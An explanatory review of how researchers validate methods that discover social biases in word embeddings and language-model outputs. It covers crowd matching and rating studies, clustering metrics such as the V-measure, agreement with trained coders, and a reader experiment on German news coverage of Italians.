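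The program then repeats the selection. It reassigns the words to their nearest groups, picks the three that score highest under the new alignment, and records their average score. After 10,000 rotations, the p-value is the share of scores that equal or beat the original, with one added as a standard correction:

p = (1 + number of rotations that score at least as high) / (10,000 + 1)

If 40 rotations reach the original score, p is 41/10,001, or about 0.004. Repeating the selection for each rotation makes the test fair. If the program had kept "tortillas, salsa, tequila" throughout, hardly any rotation would have matched the original score, and almost every association would have passed, as with the King's College filter. A correction for the number of tests then limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

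An association that passes is unlikely to be a chance result of the search, but it isn't necessarily a stereotype. "Rupees" and "lakhs" are associated with the group that includes Kamal and Rohan, presumably because news stories about India mention Indian money. "Herself" and "hers" are associated with a group of women's names because English uses those pronouns for women.

### What the crowd recognised

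To see which associations matched common stereotypes, Swinger and colleagues recruited US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They took the 12 strongest tests from each of three embeddings and gave each test to at least 18 workers. Workers matched several sets of three words to an equal number of name groups, each represented by five names. The researchers asked about society's stereotypes, not the workers' own beliefs, and paid a bonus for agreeing with the majority.

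In one test, workers had to match "registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman" with one of eight groups, four of which were mostly female. They most often chose Janice's group, which the program had also matched with those words.

The researchers decided against showing people each association and asking whether it was a stereotype, because people can justify almost any association once they have seen it. For example, someone might find a reason to associate the colour red with nearly any group. In the matching task, the workers don't know the program's answer, so they can contradict it.

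A second panel of 13 to 15 workers then rated the associations that the crowd and the program had agreed on, on a scale from 1 (inoffensive or random) to 7 (possibly very offensive).

| Embedding | Training text | Significant associations, out of a possible 768 | Crowd chose the program's group | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Google News, 100 billion words | 235 | 72% | 35% |
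| fastText | Web, 600 billion words | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | Web | 442 | 48% | 24% |

Across all three embeddings, the crowd's most common choice matched the program's 65% of the time. Random guesses would have matched about 12% of the time, since there were 8.1 groups to choose from on average. This is strong evidence that the program finds associations people know. But GloVe had by far the most statistically significant associations and the lowest agreement, so significance is not a good guide to whether people will recognise an association.

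The 65% also comes from a favourable selection of workers and associations. In pilot studies many workers didn't know the names, so the researchers added a quiz in which workers sorted 36 names into the 12 groups. Only the 37% who got more than half right went on to the main task, and they probably knew the stereotypes better than most Americans do. They saw only the strongest tests, which contained about 290 of the 837 significant associations. With 18 workers and eight groups, a choice could also be the most common with only four votes.

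A correct match doesn't always involve a stereotype, either. A worker can match "rupees" to Kamal's group by knowing where people use rupees. The offensiveness ratings help separate such matches from those that do involve stereotypes. The terms that workers both matched and rated most offensive included "illegal immigrant", "drug trafficking" and "deported", all for Miguel's group. But the paper doesn't specify the score at which an association counted as offensive, so the percentages in the last column are hard to interpret.

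### Recognising, condemning and confirming

Of Swinger's two tasks, matching words to names shows whether people recognise an association, and rating its offensiveness shows whether they condemn it. People can also say that an association is true of the world. These three judgements are independent. For example, someone may know the stereotype of the female secretary, object to it, and believe correctly that most secretaries are women.

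Psychologists had long asked people only whether they recognized stereotypes. Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022), in *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, followed the psychologists' procedure to test two language models. Participants rated 25 social groups on 16 pairs of opposite traits, such as "powerless" and "powerful" or "cold" and "warm". To stop people from giving the answers they thought would look best, each question began "As viewed by American society", and the instructions stated that the researchers were not interested in personal beliefs. Of 247 participants, 133 passed the quality checks, which included giving similar answers when rating the same group twice.

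The best of the automatic measures agreed only modestly with these ratings, with a Kendall's τ of 0.20, where 1 means two rankings are identical and around 0 means they are unrelated. The wording was also a problem, since some participants commented that they felt unqualified to speak for others. Cao and colleagues also point out that an average rating of 50 out of 100 could mean that everyone chose 50, or that half chose 0 and half chose 100.

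StereoTales instead asks about condemning and confirming. Le Jeune and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI testing company Giskard, had 23 language models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as "woman" or "low income", and a situation, such as a job interview. Three language models, including two of the 23, then read each story and recorded the character's other attributes from a fixed list. For example, they might record that a woman was Christian and had an office job. In 30 stories that the researchers checked by hand, the models' labels contradicted theirs on 4.8% of attributes.

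The study doesn't use clustering. It runs statistical tests on pairs of attributes and keeps those that are significant and have a lift of at least 2:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

If 20% of the women in the stories had administrative jobs, compared with 8% of all characters, the lift would be 2.5. This procedure produced 1,580 associations. Asking people about them shows how people respond to associations found by a machine, but it isn't evidence about bias clusters in particular.

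A panel of 247 people in the UK rated 50 associations each, and about eight people judged each one. They indicated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that an association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and separately whether the pattern was common in real-world data. Le Jeune and colleagues counted an association as harmful if its median rating was 4 ("agree") or higher. About 15% of the associations did, and each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 of them.

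The same models also rated the associations. Their average ratings had a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rank orders) of 0.62 with the human averages. People and models differed most on attributes including age, religion and education.

The panel answered the two questions differently. Of the 50 associations with the highest harm ratings, the panel judged 26 to be common in reality and 18 not to be, and reached no clear verdict on the other six. They rated the link between women and administrative jobs as both harmful and common, the link between Jewish people and finance as harmful but not common, and the link between children and homelessness as neither. A researcher who asked only whether an association was realistic would have dismissed many that the panel considered harmful.

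The question about harm is still ambiguous. The instructions define a harmful stereotype as a "widely held belief" that could contribute to prejudice, but then ask participants for their own view rather than society's. A participant who disagrees may mean that few people hold the belief, or that it does no harm. The association ranked fifth most harmful links living in a city with having no children, which is not a familiar prejudice. (An appendix describes the scale as running from "not acceptable" to "fully acceptable", which would reverse its meaning, but the instructions shown to participants match the main text.) So few people rated each association that one person's answer can decide whether it counts as harmful.

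### When a stereotype seems true

People who believe a stereotype may not object to it, even when the questions are careful. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) found clear examples in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They gave a language model personas from different social groups and had it make everyday decisions, such as whether to book a service online. Again using statistical tests rather than clusters, they collected 506 situations in which the model's choices differed significantly between groups. Then 500 American adults compared pairs of cases from a set of 306 and chose which one should have priority in a review of AI bias.

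In one case, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that the AI had portrayed women as scared. Another accepted the result because they thought it matched how a woman would behave. Alexander and colleagues analysed participants' written explanations and found 28 in which participants dismissed a difference as realistic and 13 in which they defended one by citing a stereotype, such as that men are less involved with children.

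Participants also flagged differences for opposite reasons. In 40 explanations they objected that a difference was a stereotype, and in 51 that it did not fit what they expected of the group. One participant doubted a result in which men called a child's carers more often than women did, saying that women are "more attentive to children's needs". If researchers had counted only the votes, this objection would have looked like concern about bias.

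One participant's choice was also a poor predictor of another's. On the pairs that many participants saw, two people picked the same case only 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. But in the combined votes of all 500 participants, 36 cases had significantly higher priority and 34 significantly lower, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices. Because the question was about priorities, the low agreement between individuals doesn't show that people can't agree on what a stereotype is. Two people can agree that both cases are stereotypes and still disagree about which is more urgent.

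The usual way to guard against this problem is to ask people only whether they recognise a stereotype. *SeeGULL* (2023), a collection of stereotypes about nationalities and regions, asks annotators whether they know that a stereotype exists in society, regardless of whether they believe it. Someone who thinks women are more fearful can still report that this is a common view of women, but they are less likely to do so if they see it as a plain fact.

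### Who the raters are

People recognize different stereotypes depending on where they live and whom they have listened to. SeeGULL therefore had annotators from 16 countries judge stereotypes about their own regions. A separate group, who shared those regional identities but lived in the United States, judged them too, so South Asians in South Asia and South Asians in America could give different answers about the same association.

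StereoTales instead used a panel of raters who all lived in Britain, 89.9% of them White, although its stories were in ten languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian. Le Jeune and colleagues say this was deliberate. They argue that people from different cultures would disagree more and that averaging their ratings would weaken the signal, whereas a uniform panel gives a consistent reference point. They accept that British raters will miss stereotypes they have never come across, so they treat their count of harmful associations as a lower bound.

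This argument is reasonable for comparing models with one another, but less convincing for checking whether an association is a stereotype, because panelists may disagree little just because they all lack the same knowledge. Half of the harmful associations the models produced appeared in no more than two languages, and a local panel would matter most for those.

Researchers also have to decide how many raters must agree. *SeeGULL Multilingual* (2024), which extends the collection to 23 combinations of language and country, keeps an association if at least one of three annotators marks it as a stereotype. This lenient rule makes sense when raters are asked whether they recognize a stereotype, because one person having heard it is evidence that it exists, even if two others haven't, since their not having heard it is only weak evidence against it. But the rule also lets through more mistakes.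 If each annotator independently mismarked 10% of harmless associations, 27% would get at least one mark (1 − 0.9³). When raters are asked whether they condemn an association, a yes is not stronger evidence than a no, so a median or a majority is easier to justify.

### Leading the raters

Most later studies show people the association and ask for their opinion, a design that Swinger and colleagues avoided. Participants in StereoTales also read worked examples first. The instructions described the link between old age and retirement as "generally benign", and said that a link between basic education and conservative politics could be seen as reinforcing a harmful stereotype. Ten of the 50 associations with the highest harm ratings involve basic education. This may be because calling a group poorly educated is insulting, but the example could also have contributed, and the study had no comparison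 group that didn't see it.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for asking people directly whether an association is a stereotype. The study is about image generators, but it includes 100 associations from older collections of stereotypes written by people. Twelve raters judged whether each was a real stereotype, and answered "yes" 75.9% of the time and "no" 7.3% of the time. About a quarter of the answers were not a clear yes even though the associations came from people, so nobody should expect machine-made associations to do much better. The 75.9% can't be compared with Swinger's 65%, because choosing among eight groups is much harder than saying yes.

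When asked, people also readily describe group differences that barely exist. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed people abstract art and inkblots, which have no agreed meaning. Some participants described what they saw, and others predicted what members of a group, such as men or women, would see. Language models then guessed the group from the words alone. They were right between 46% and 60% of the time for people's own descriptions, which is close to chance, and between 57% and 79% of the time for the predictions.

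This is a serious problem for yes-or-no questions, because a rater who can imagine a stereotype may report that it exists. It matters less for the matching task, since workers who invent a connection between words and names have no reason to invent the one the program found. A simple control would be to mix random sets of words with the real associations and see how often people accept them, but neither StereoTales nor IMPLICIT-Bench reports such a control.

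For well-known stereotypes, the question format may not make much difference. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) asked 97 people several kinds of question. Women came out highest on warmth and men highest on competence, whether participants rated groups on these traits or picked one word from a list of twenty. But these are among the most thoroughly studied stereotypes in psychology, and a discovery method is meant to find less familiar ones.

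Clusters are also harder to judge, because raters first have to work out what the words have in common. A cluster such as "casual", "flirt" and "bumble" could suggest promiscuity to one rater and a dating app to another. Swinger's workers saw only three words at a time, and StereoTales reduces every association to a single sentence. Some researchers don't use raters. For *OASIS*, a method for finding stereotypes in generated images, the researchers group the images by similarity and then pick out the stereotyped clusters by eye (*OASIS Uncovers*, 2025).

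### What raters never see

All of these studies ask people about associations that a program has already found. The answers can show precision, the share of those associations that are stereotypes, but not recall, the share of a society's stereotypes that the program found. A program that found only a few well-known stereotypes would get excellent ratings even if it missed hundreds of others.

However many groups Swinger and colleagues asked for, no cluster of first names represented Asian Americans, possibly because many Asian American parents choose first names that are common among other Americans. The workers who judged the first-name associations could not have noticed that this group was missing. When Swinger and colleagues used surnames instead, a largely Asian group appeared (Yu, Tamashiro, Heng, Feng, Nakamura and 393 others), with its own associations. StereoTales reports very few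 associations involving transgender characters. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute this largely to the models used to read the stories, which usually recorded whether a character was transgender as "unknown".

To measure recall, researchers have to collect stereotypes from people first. *AfriStereo* (2025) starts with stereotypes that people supplied and uses embeddings only to merge similar answers. A researcher could check how many entries in such a collection a discovery method finds. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) uses a related design to study writing style, not bias. Annotators named the style features they would want to control before the researchers compared their answers with the features a program had found. The annotators agreed with one another only 47.2% of the time, so a list from a few people is also an incomplete standard.

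Cao and colleagues did calculate recall, for stereotypes of groups defined by both race and gender, such as Black women. They compared the language model's associations with stereotypes that Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau had collected from people in a 2013 study. The associations had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.65, compared with 0.72 and 0.50 for random guessing. The precision was high but only 0.11 above guessing, and the associations left out about a third of the stereotypes that people had reported.

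## Comparing clusters with the categories of trained coders

People who rate associations one at a time usually don't see the texts the associations came from, so they can report that a stereotype exists in their society but not whether a particular forum or newspaper expresses it. Researchers in content analysis, the branch of media research that sorts texts into categories, therefore count a cluster as valid if it matches how trained coders sort the texts.

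One argument for this view depends on what the clusters are supposed to describe. Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025) note in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed* that early studies of word embeddings checked their scores against facts outside the texts, such as the share of women in each occupation. That standard fails when researchers expect the texts to misrepresent the world. If newspapers exaggerate how often immigrants commit crimes, a valid measure of the coverage should differ from the crime statistics. The better standard in such cases is what the coverage conveys to its readers. Müller and colleagues call this semantic validity, a term from Klaus Krippendorff's work on content analysis.

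Coding also has practical advantages. Coders can read the same posts that the program processed, whereas earlier qualitative studies may have used other posts from other years. Coders follow rules that someone wrote before seeing the clusters, so nobody can adjust the categories to fit the output. Their agreement with one another also gives researchers a standard for judging the program. If it agrees with two coders about as well as they agree with each other, it could reasonably replace one of them, which is what a researcher with millions of posts wants.

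### Scoring one grouping against another

Cohen's kappa can't be used when coders and clusters don't share categories. Researchers could instead pair each cluster with the category it most resembles and count the matches, but the items outside those pairs would not affect the result. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007) call this the "problem of matching" in *V-Measure* and avoid it with a score based on entropy.

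Entropy measures how uncertain we are about which group a randomly chosen item belongs to. If the groups are equal in size, it is the base-2 logarithm of their number, in units called bits. Four equal groups have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right group. Let C stand for the coders' categories and K for the clusters. H(C) is the uncertainty about an item's category, and H(C|K) is the uncertainty that remains once we know its cluster. The V-measure combines two quantities:

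homogeneity: h = 1 − H(C|K) / H(C)

completeness: c = 1 − H(K|C) / H(K)

V = 2hc / (h + c)

According to the Clustering.jl documentation page *V-measure*, homogeneity is highest when each cluster contains items from as few categories as possible, and completeness is highest when all the items in a category are in one cluster. V is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. The scikit-learn documentation page *sklearn.metrics.v_measure_score* points out that swapping the two groupings doesn't change V. Researchers can therefore use it to compare any two groupings of the same items, even if they don't know which is correct.

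V is easy to misread when the groups are small. Suppose coders sort eight phrases into four pairs with the same meaning, such as "supportive" and "gives support". A program that does nothing leaves each phrase in a cluster of its own. Knowing the cluster then tells us the category exactly, so H(C|K) is 0 and homogeneity is 1. The eight clusters have an entropy of 3 bits. Knowing the category leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, because the phrase could be in either of two clusters, so completeness is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. That gives

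V = (2 × 1 × 0.67) / (1 + 0.67) ≈ 0.80

The same phrases grouped in other ways give these scores:

| What the program does with the eight phrases | Homogeneity | Completeness | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the four pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves every phrase on its own | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Makes two clusters, each with two whole pairs | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Makes four pairs, all of them wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
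| Puts everything in one cluster | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A program that leaves every phrase in its own cluster scores higher than one that keeps every pair together but puts some pairs in the same cluster. Even a program that gives every phrase the wrong partner scores 0.50.

The problem gets worse with more items. If n phrases belong in pairs, a program that leaves each phrase in its own cluster gets a completeness of 1 − 1/log₂ n, which rises towards 1 as n grows. A V-measure for clusters as small as those from r/TheRedPill, which averaged about two words, would therefore mean little unless compared with the score for no clustering. The adjusted Rand index avoids this problem. It counts the pairs of items that both groupings put together and subtracts the number expected by chance, so a program that merges nothing gets 0.

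### A V-measure of 0.94

Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, report a V-measure of 0.94 for part of a method for finding bias in stories written by language models. They asked three models for stories of up to ten sentences about characters of different genders, races and religions, set in 87 places, including a gym, a bank and a courthouse. One prompt, for instance, was for a story about John and Emily at school. Each complete set of two-character prompts produced almost 30,000 stories.

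A separate language model then lists each character's defining traits, removes any that the story doesn't support, and splits compound traits into parts, so "confident public speaker" becomes "confident" and "public speaker". The program computes an embedding for every phrase and merges phrases whose cosine similarity passes 0.63. For example, "engages in friendly banter" and "participates in friendly banter" become a single concept. The program keeps the concepts that are more common for one social group in a given type of place, and the language model then discards those that belong to the group by definition, such as "female".

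To check the merging, Pan and colleagues annotated the phrases from 50 stories themselves. Homogeneity was 1, so the program never merged phrases that they considered different. Completeness was 0.89, because the program kept some phrases with the same meaning separate. They also checked the extraction of traits, which had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.99.

A program that merged nothing could get almost the same high scores for merging. If the 50 stories yielded 400 phrases that formed 200 pairs, leaving every phrase on its own would give a homogeneity of 1, a completeness of 0.88 and a V-measure of 0.94. Pan and colleagues don't report how many phrases there were or what the unmerged list would have scored, so readers can't tell how much the merging contributed. They chose the threshold of 0.63 because it gave a good balance of the same three scores, and they don't mention using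 a separate sample to choose it. They also don't report how often the annotators agreed with one another.

Even a flawless result would validate only the grouping of phrases. Whether an association is a bias depends on the later steps, starting with the comparison between groups. For a concept Y and a group A, the program calculates a distinctiveness score:

S(Y, A) = (n_A(Y) − smallest n_B(Y)) / N_A

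Here n_A(Y) is the number of trait lists for group A that contain concept Y, N_A is the total number of lists for that group, and the smallest n_B(Y) is the lowest count among the other groups. The program keeps a concept if its score is above zero and its frequency differs significantly between groups in a chi-squared test.

A high score doesn't require a concept to be much more frequent for one group than for any other, although Pan and colleagues interpret it that way. Suppose "hopeful" appears in 60 of 1,000 lists for Christian characters, 58 for Jewish, 55 for Muslim and 30 for Buddhist characters. The chi-squared test would be significant and the first three groups would have positive scores, so the program would record "hopeful" as a distinctive association of all three, even though their counts hardly differ. The published results contain similar overlaps, such as being nervous in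 a healthcare setting, which is among the strongest associations for both White and Asian characters.

The differences can also be tiny. In the basic two-character stories, the average score for women's associations was 0.0045, so the share of lists containing a typical concept was about half a percentage point higher for women than for men. The researchers tested each concept at a significance threshold of 0.05 and mention no correction for the number of tests.

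The final filter removes only what is true by definition. Pan and colleagues checked it on 100 concepts and found it was right about 98% of the time. People who aren't Buddhists can also meditate, so "meditates" passes the filter and becomes a bias association for characters the prompt introduced as Buddhists. It appears repeatedly among the strongest associations for religion. Some other associations, such as the one between Asian characters and "struggles to communicate", do look like stereotypes. Finding out how many are would require coding the stories for stereotyping, which was not part of the check on 50 stories.

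### Concrete topics and abstract ones

Sociologists made a more direct comparison, though they studied news coverage of inequality rather than biased language. In *The Future of Coding*, Nelson, Burk and colleagues (2021) ran three kinds of program on 1,253 news articles that coders had sorted by hand. One kind counted words from a dictionary, another learned from the coders' decisions, and the third grouped the articles without any labels. The programs that learned from the coders reproduced the hand coding best.

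This is not surprising, since those programs were trained on the coders' decisions. A clustering program has no access to the codebook, so it might separate articles about taxes from articles about schools when the coders wanted to know whether an article discussed inequality at all. Both groupings could be sensible and still not match.

In *What Users Think of Generative AI*, Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026) clustered 17,012 app store reviews of six AI chatbots. The study is not about bias, but it reports both how well the coders agreed with each other and how well the clusters agreed with the coders. The researchers used BERTopic, which computes an embedding for each text, compresses the embedding to a few numbers, finds dense groups of texts and lists the most typical words in each group. It found 24 topics and left 27% of the reviews unassigned because they fit none of them.

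The researchers drew up a codebook with 12 codes, including "account", "pricing", "privacy" and "trust", after reading 50 other reviews. Two coders practised on small batches and then separately gave each of 300 reviews one main code, without seeing BERTopic's topics. They chose the same code for 62.7% of the reviews, with a kappa of 0.544. One of them, the study's first author, then settled the 112 disagreements to produce the final codes.

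The researchers matched each BERTopic topic to one of the 12 codes. The kappa between BERTopic and the final codes was 0.241, less than half the kappa between the two coders. Even 0.241 overstates the agreement, because it covers only the 234 reviews that BERTopic assigned to a topic.

Agreement varied widely between codes. BERTopic and the coders agreed on 75% of the reviews about accounts, 73% of those that compared apps and 67% of those about language, but on almost none about usability and none about trust and privacy. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. People who can't sign in write "phone", "number" and "account", while people who distrust an app can say so in many different ways. BERTopic put most of the reviews about trust, privacy and usability into large general topics, such as positive experiences with the app.

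The zero agreement scores reflect missing topics as well as bad sorting. If no topic corresponds to a code, agreement on that code will be zero however the program sorts the reviews. None of the 20 largest topics is about privacy. The only one with "trust" in its label has "chinese", "language" and "english" as its leading words, and many of its reviews complain that the DeepSeek app answers English questions in Chinese.

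The coders found the abstract codes difficult too. The task seems to have been the problem rather than careless coding, since two coders reached a kappa of 0.894 when they labelled the same sample of reviews as positive, neutral or negative. Reviews that compared apps only partly fit this pattern. BERTopic did well on them, although the two coders agreed less often on this code than on any other. Such reviews tend to mention "chatgpt", which makes them easy to cluster, but a person still has to decide whether the comparison is the main point.

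Stereotyping is probably more like trust than like trouble signing in, because a post can demean women without using any typical words. If so, clusters will agree with coders best where a bias has its own vocabulary, such as comments on looks, and worst where it depends on tone or implication. This is an inference from app reviews, so 0.241 is not an estimate for bias clusters.

### Letting readers name the clusters

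A fixed codebook puts clusters at a disadvantage, because a sensible category gets no credit if the coders had not thought of it. In *PROXANN*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) instead first ask people what a cluster is about, and then check whether that description fits other texts in the cluster.

Each annotator works on a single cluster. They read seven of its texts and 15 typical words, and write a label. They then see seven new texts, ranging from the most typical of the cluster to one that hardly belongs, and rate from 1 to 5 how well each fits the label. Finally, they rank those seven texts by how well they represent it. If the cluster is good, the annotators' ratings should agree with one another and follow the program's ordering of the texts.

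The researchers tried this on Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills in the US Congress, again not on biased language. They compared BERTopic with two other programs, one of which was a version of latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a 2003 method that uses word counts instead of embeddings. Annotators often produced similar labels. For an LDA topic with the words "act", "consumer", "credit" and "employee", three annotators wrote "Individual Protection Laws", "Labor Laws and Protections" and "Proposed employee protections".

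Low agreement could mean that a cluster is incoherent or that the task is confusing. To tell these apart, Hoyle and colleagues also built clusters from Wikipedia's existing category labels. Annotators' ratings of those clusters had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80. Alpha corrects for chance, as kappa does, but also handles several raters and ordered scales. The programs' own clusters averaged between 0.55 and 0.71 on Wikipedia and between 0.31 and 0.37 on the bills. Since annotators could do the task well when the clusters were good, the low values suggest incoherent clusters rather than a confusing task. In the worst cases, a cluster combined several subjects, and annotators wrote different labels depending on which subject they noticed.

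Annotators also generally agreed with one another more than with the programs. LDA matched their judgements best and BERTopic worst. For several BERTopic clusters the correlation was negative, meaning that annotators tended to think the texts BERTopic ranked as most typical fitted worst.

To apply the method to bias, readers would label the posts behind a cluster before seeing anyone else's interpretation. This would be an improvement on letting the people who built a program name its clusters. If the readers' labels agreed, that would establish that a cluster such as "looks" describes a consistent set of posts, but not that the posts are biased, because readers can also agree about a harmless category.

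Many researchers replace human readers with an automatic score called NPMI, which measures how often a cluster's top words occur together. In the study by Hoyle and colleagues, NPMI had no positive relationship with human judgements, with correlations between −0.18 and 0.01. Language models did better on the same tasks, and the best agreed with the annotators about as well as another annotator would have. But Hoyle and colleagues warn that a language model replaces only one person, and disagreement among several people is one of the clearest signs of a bad cluster.

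In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science. They collected almost 4,000 judgements from ten philosophy students on the output of six programs. In one task, students saw the four leading words of a topic mixed with one word from elsewhere and had to pick the intruder, which is easy only if the four belong together. Top2Vec, which is based on embeddings, had the highest automatic coherence scores, between 0.72 and 0.80, but students found the intruder in its topics only 69% of the time, the worst result of the six. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence scores, between 0.52 and 0.62, but students found the intruder in its topics 90% of the time, the best result.

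Automatic scores did better on a second question, whether topics differ from one another. Students saw eight words and had to decide whether they came from one topic or two. Top2Vec had the best results and the highest automatic score for diversity, which is the number of different top words divided by the total number of top words. But the students agreed with one another much less on this task, with a kappa of 0.270, compared with 0.688 for finding intruders.

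BERTopic came first when students judged lists of words, but last when Hoyle and colleagues' annotators judged whole texts. The two studies used different texts and settings, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a word list can look coherent when the texts behind it are a poor match. This matters for bias clusters because researchers usually publish and interpret the word lists.

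### Associations that no single text contains

Coding texts one at a time assumes that what is being measured can be found in individual texts, as when a coder decides whether a review is about pricing. Müller and colleagues object that an association in word embeddings can't be located in a single text. The embeddings pool every context in which a word occurs, so the resulting score describes the whole collection, and researchers can't divide it into scores for individual articles.

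A program can report an association that coders would not find even if they had time to read every article. Müller and colleagues give an example in which one article mentions an Italian actor who keeps family matters private, and another praises an actor's admirable performance. Neither article links Italians with admiration, so a coder who read them separately would be right not to mark that association in either. But "actor" appears near "Italian" in one and near "admirable" in the other. With enough sentences like these, the vector for "Italian" moves towards the vectors for words of admiration. The program and the coders could therefore disagree and both be correct.

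Müller and other researchers faced this problem in an earlier study of 697,913 German news articles. They measured whether the names of ethnic and religious groups lay closer to words for fear or for admiration. They wrote that a proper check would require people to read the entire collection and report which biases they had picked up. At three minutes an article, reading them all would take one person about 17 years of full-time work.

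The objection is convincing for indirect associations, but many associations are direct. If "gorgeous" lies close to "she" because forum members call women gorgeous, coders can read the posts where they do so. Suppose coders sampled posts from a forum and found remarks about looks in 12% of the posts about women and 3% of the posts about men. The gap of nine percentage points would describe the whole forum, even though the coders judged single posts, and researchers could compare it with the strength of a cluster about looks. The comparison would miss only the indirect associations, which run through words such as "actor". The objection also doesn't apply to the method of Pan and colleagues, because their counts come from individual stories that anyone can check.

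### An experiment with newspaper readers

Müller and colleagues tested indirect associations with an experiment instead of coding. They reasoned that if the score measures something the texts convey, people who read sentences with a stronger association should notice more of it.

The score they wanted to validate is a single-word version of the association test. It is positive if "Italiener" (Italian or Italians) lies closer to a list of admiration words than to a list of fear words, and negative if the reverse is true. The researchers chose Italians because the earlier study had found coverage of them balanced between the two emotions.

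The researchers first looked for words that were close to one emotion and far from the other, such as "actor" for admiration and "escalation" for fear. They then searched the news articles for pairs of sentences in which one mentioned an Italian and one of these linking words, and the other connected the linking word to an openly emotional one. In one fear pair, an Italian politician blames the government for an escalation, and a mayor elsewhere fears an escalation of violence. A third set, the control, contained neither the emotional words nor the linking words. Each set had 347 pairs. The articles didn't contain enough fear sentences about Italians, so they took sentences about Spaniards and changed the nationality.

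Next they checked whether the sentences moved the score. They removed every mention of Italians from the news collection, inserted one of the three sets of sentences, and trained new embeddings. They did this 100 times for each set, because a word with only a few hundred mentions gets an unstable vector. The typical score was positive for the admiration set and negative for the fear set. The control set's typical score was between the two, closer to admiration, and some of its scores overlapped with those of the admiration set.

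Finally, 1,937 members of a German survey panel each read 50 sentences from one of the sets, in random order. The instructions were to pay attention to the journalists' language and did not mention Italians. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how positively the sentences portrayed Italians and how much admiration and fear they expressed towards them.

| Rating | Share of variation explained by the set of sentences (η²) | Result |
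|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative portrayal | 0.20 | Most negative for fear, most positive for admiration |
| Admiration | 0.21 | Highest for admiration, lowest for fear |
| Fear | 0.16 | Highest for fear, no lower for admiration than for the control |

The researchers had planned for an effect of 0.02, so these differences are large. The only prediction that failed was that the admiration sentences would seem less fearful than the control. Müller and colleagues conclude that fear and admiration may not be opposite ends of one scale, although the score is based on that assumption. A score that subtracts one emotion from the other can't distinguish more admiration from less fear, and the readers' ratings revealed this limitation. Participants also placed the control closer to the admiration sentences than to the fear sentences, as the score had.

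The experiment shows that people can check a corpus-level measure without reading the corpus. Because the researchers randomly assigned participants to sentences, the sentences must have caused the differences in ratings. The design also uses the impressions of hundreds of ordinary readers, which Müller and colleagues think are better suited to subtle associations than the deliberate judgement of one or two coders.

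It is less clear that readers responded to the indirect link. Half of the sentences in the fear set expressed fear of other things, such as violence in a region. Someone who has just read 25 of those may rate Italians worse because the whole set was gloomy. Some of the sentences about Italians were also not neutral in themselves, for example when a politician blames others for an escalation. The experiment had no condition that combined the same fearful sentences with unrelated, neutral sentences about Italians. If ratings had been just as negative in that condition, the linking words could not have been the cause.

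The sentences were also far more concentrated than real news. Participants read both halves of each link within about ten minutes, whereas a newspaper reader might see them months apart or never. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that small, carefully assembled sets may not represent a large and noisy collection. They had also used the embeddings to find the linking words, so the experiment tested the score where it was likely to perform best. Because the experiment had only three levels of association, it can show that the score ranks the sets in the same order as readers do, but not whether a score twice as high means an association twice as strong to a reader.

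The experiment answers part of the objection. It gives good evidence that readers notice a difference in the same direction when this score differs sharply between sets of sentences, but little evidence that the original 697,913 articles left their readers with the associations the score measured in them. Müller and colleagues call the experiment a first step, limited to one group and to embeddings that give each word a single vector, and recommend a new validation for every application. This would be slow, since training the embeddings for the main analysis alone took seven days.

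The experiment also tested a score that used emotions chosen in advance rather than clusters discovered by a program. A version for bias clusters could give one group of readers posts that contain a cluster's words, give another group posts from the same forum without those words, and ask both groups to describe how the posts portray women. The researchers would have to decide whom to ask. Participants in the German experiment were on average 53 years old, and 84% had the country's highest school qualification. Müller and colleagues point out that Italian immigrants might have read the same sentences differently, and suggest including more members of the group concerned when the aim is to assess possible harm.

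## Defining the bias first and testing against other measures

The score tested in the German newspaper experiment treats fear and admiration as opposite ends of one scale, but readers' ratings cast doubt on that idea. Closer agreement between the score and the readers' ratings would not have resolved this doubt, because it concerns the construct. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore want researchers to define the bias before comparing measures. A definition leads to several predictions, and a single correlation with human coding or earlier studies tests only one of them.

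### Why a match needs a definition

The main argument for defining the bias before testing a measure is that the same result can count for or against the measure, depending on the definition. Van der Wal and colleagues give the example of a measure that correlates with grammatical gender. Researchers who think grammar has nothing to do with bias will see the correlation as a flaw, while those who regard grammatical gender as one component of gender bias will see it as evidence that the measure works.

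Similarly, "niece" and "brides" in the Google News clusters are errors only if the definition of gender bias excludes associations that follow from a word's meaning. Two people who define bias differently could therefore disagree about whether the method succeeded, even if they agree about every word in the clusters.

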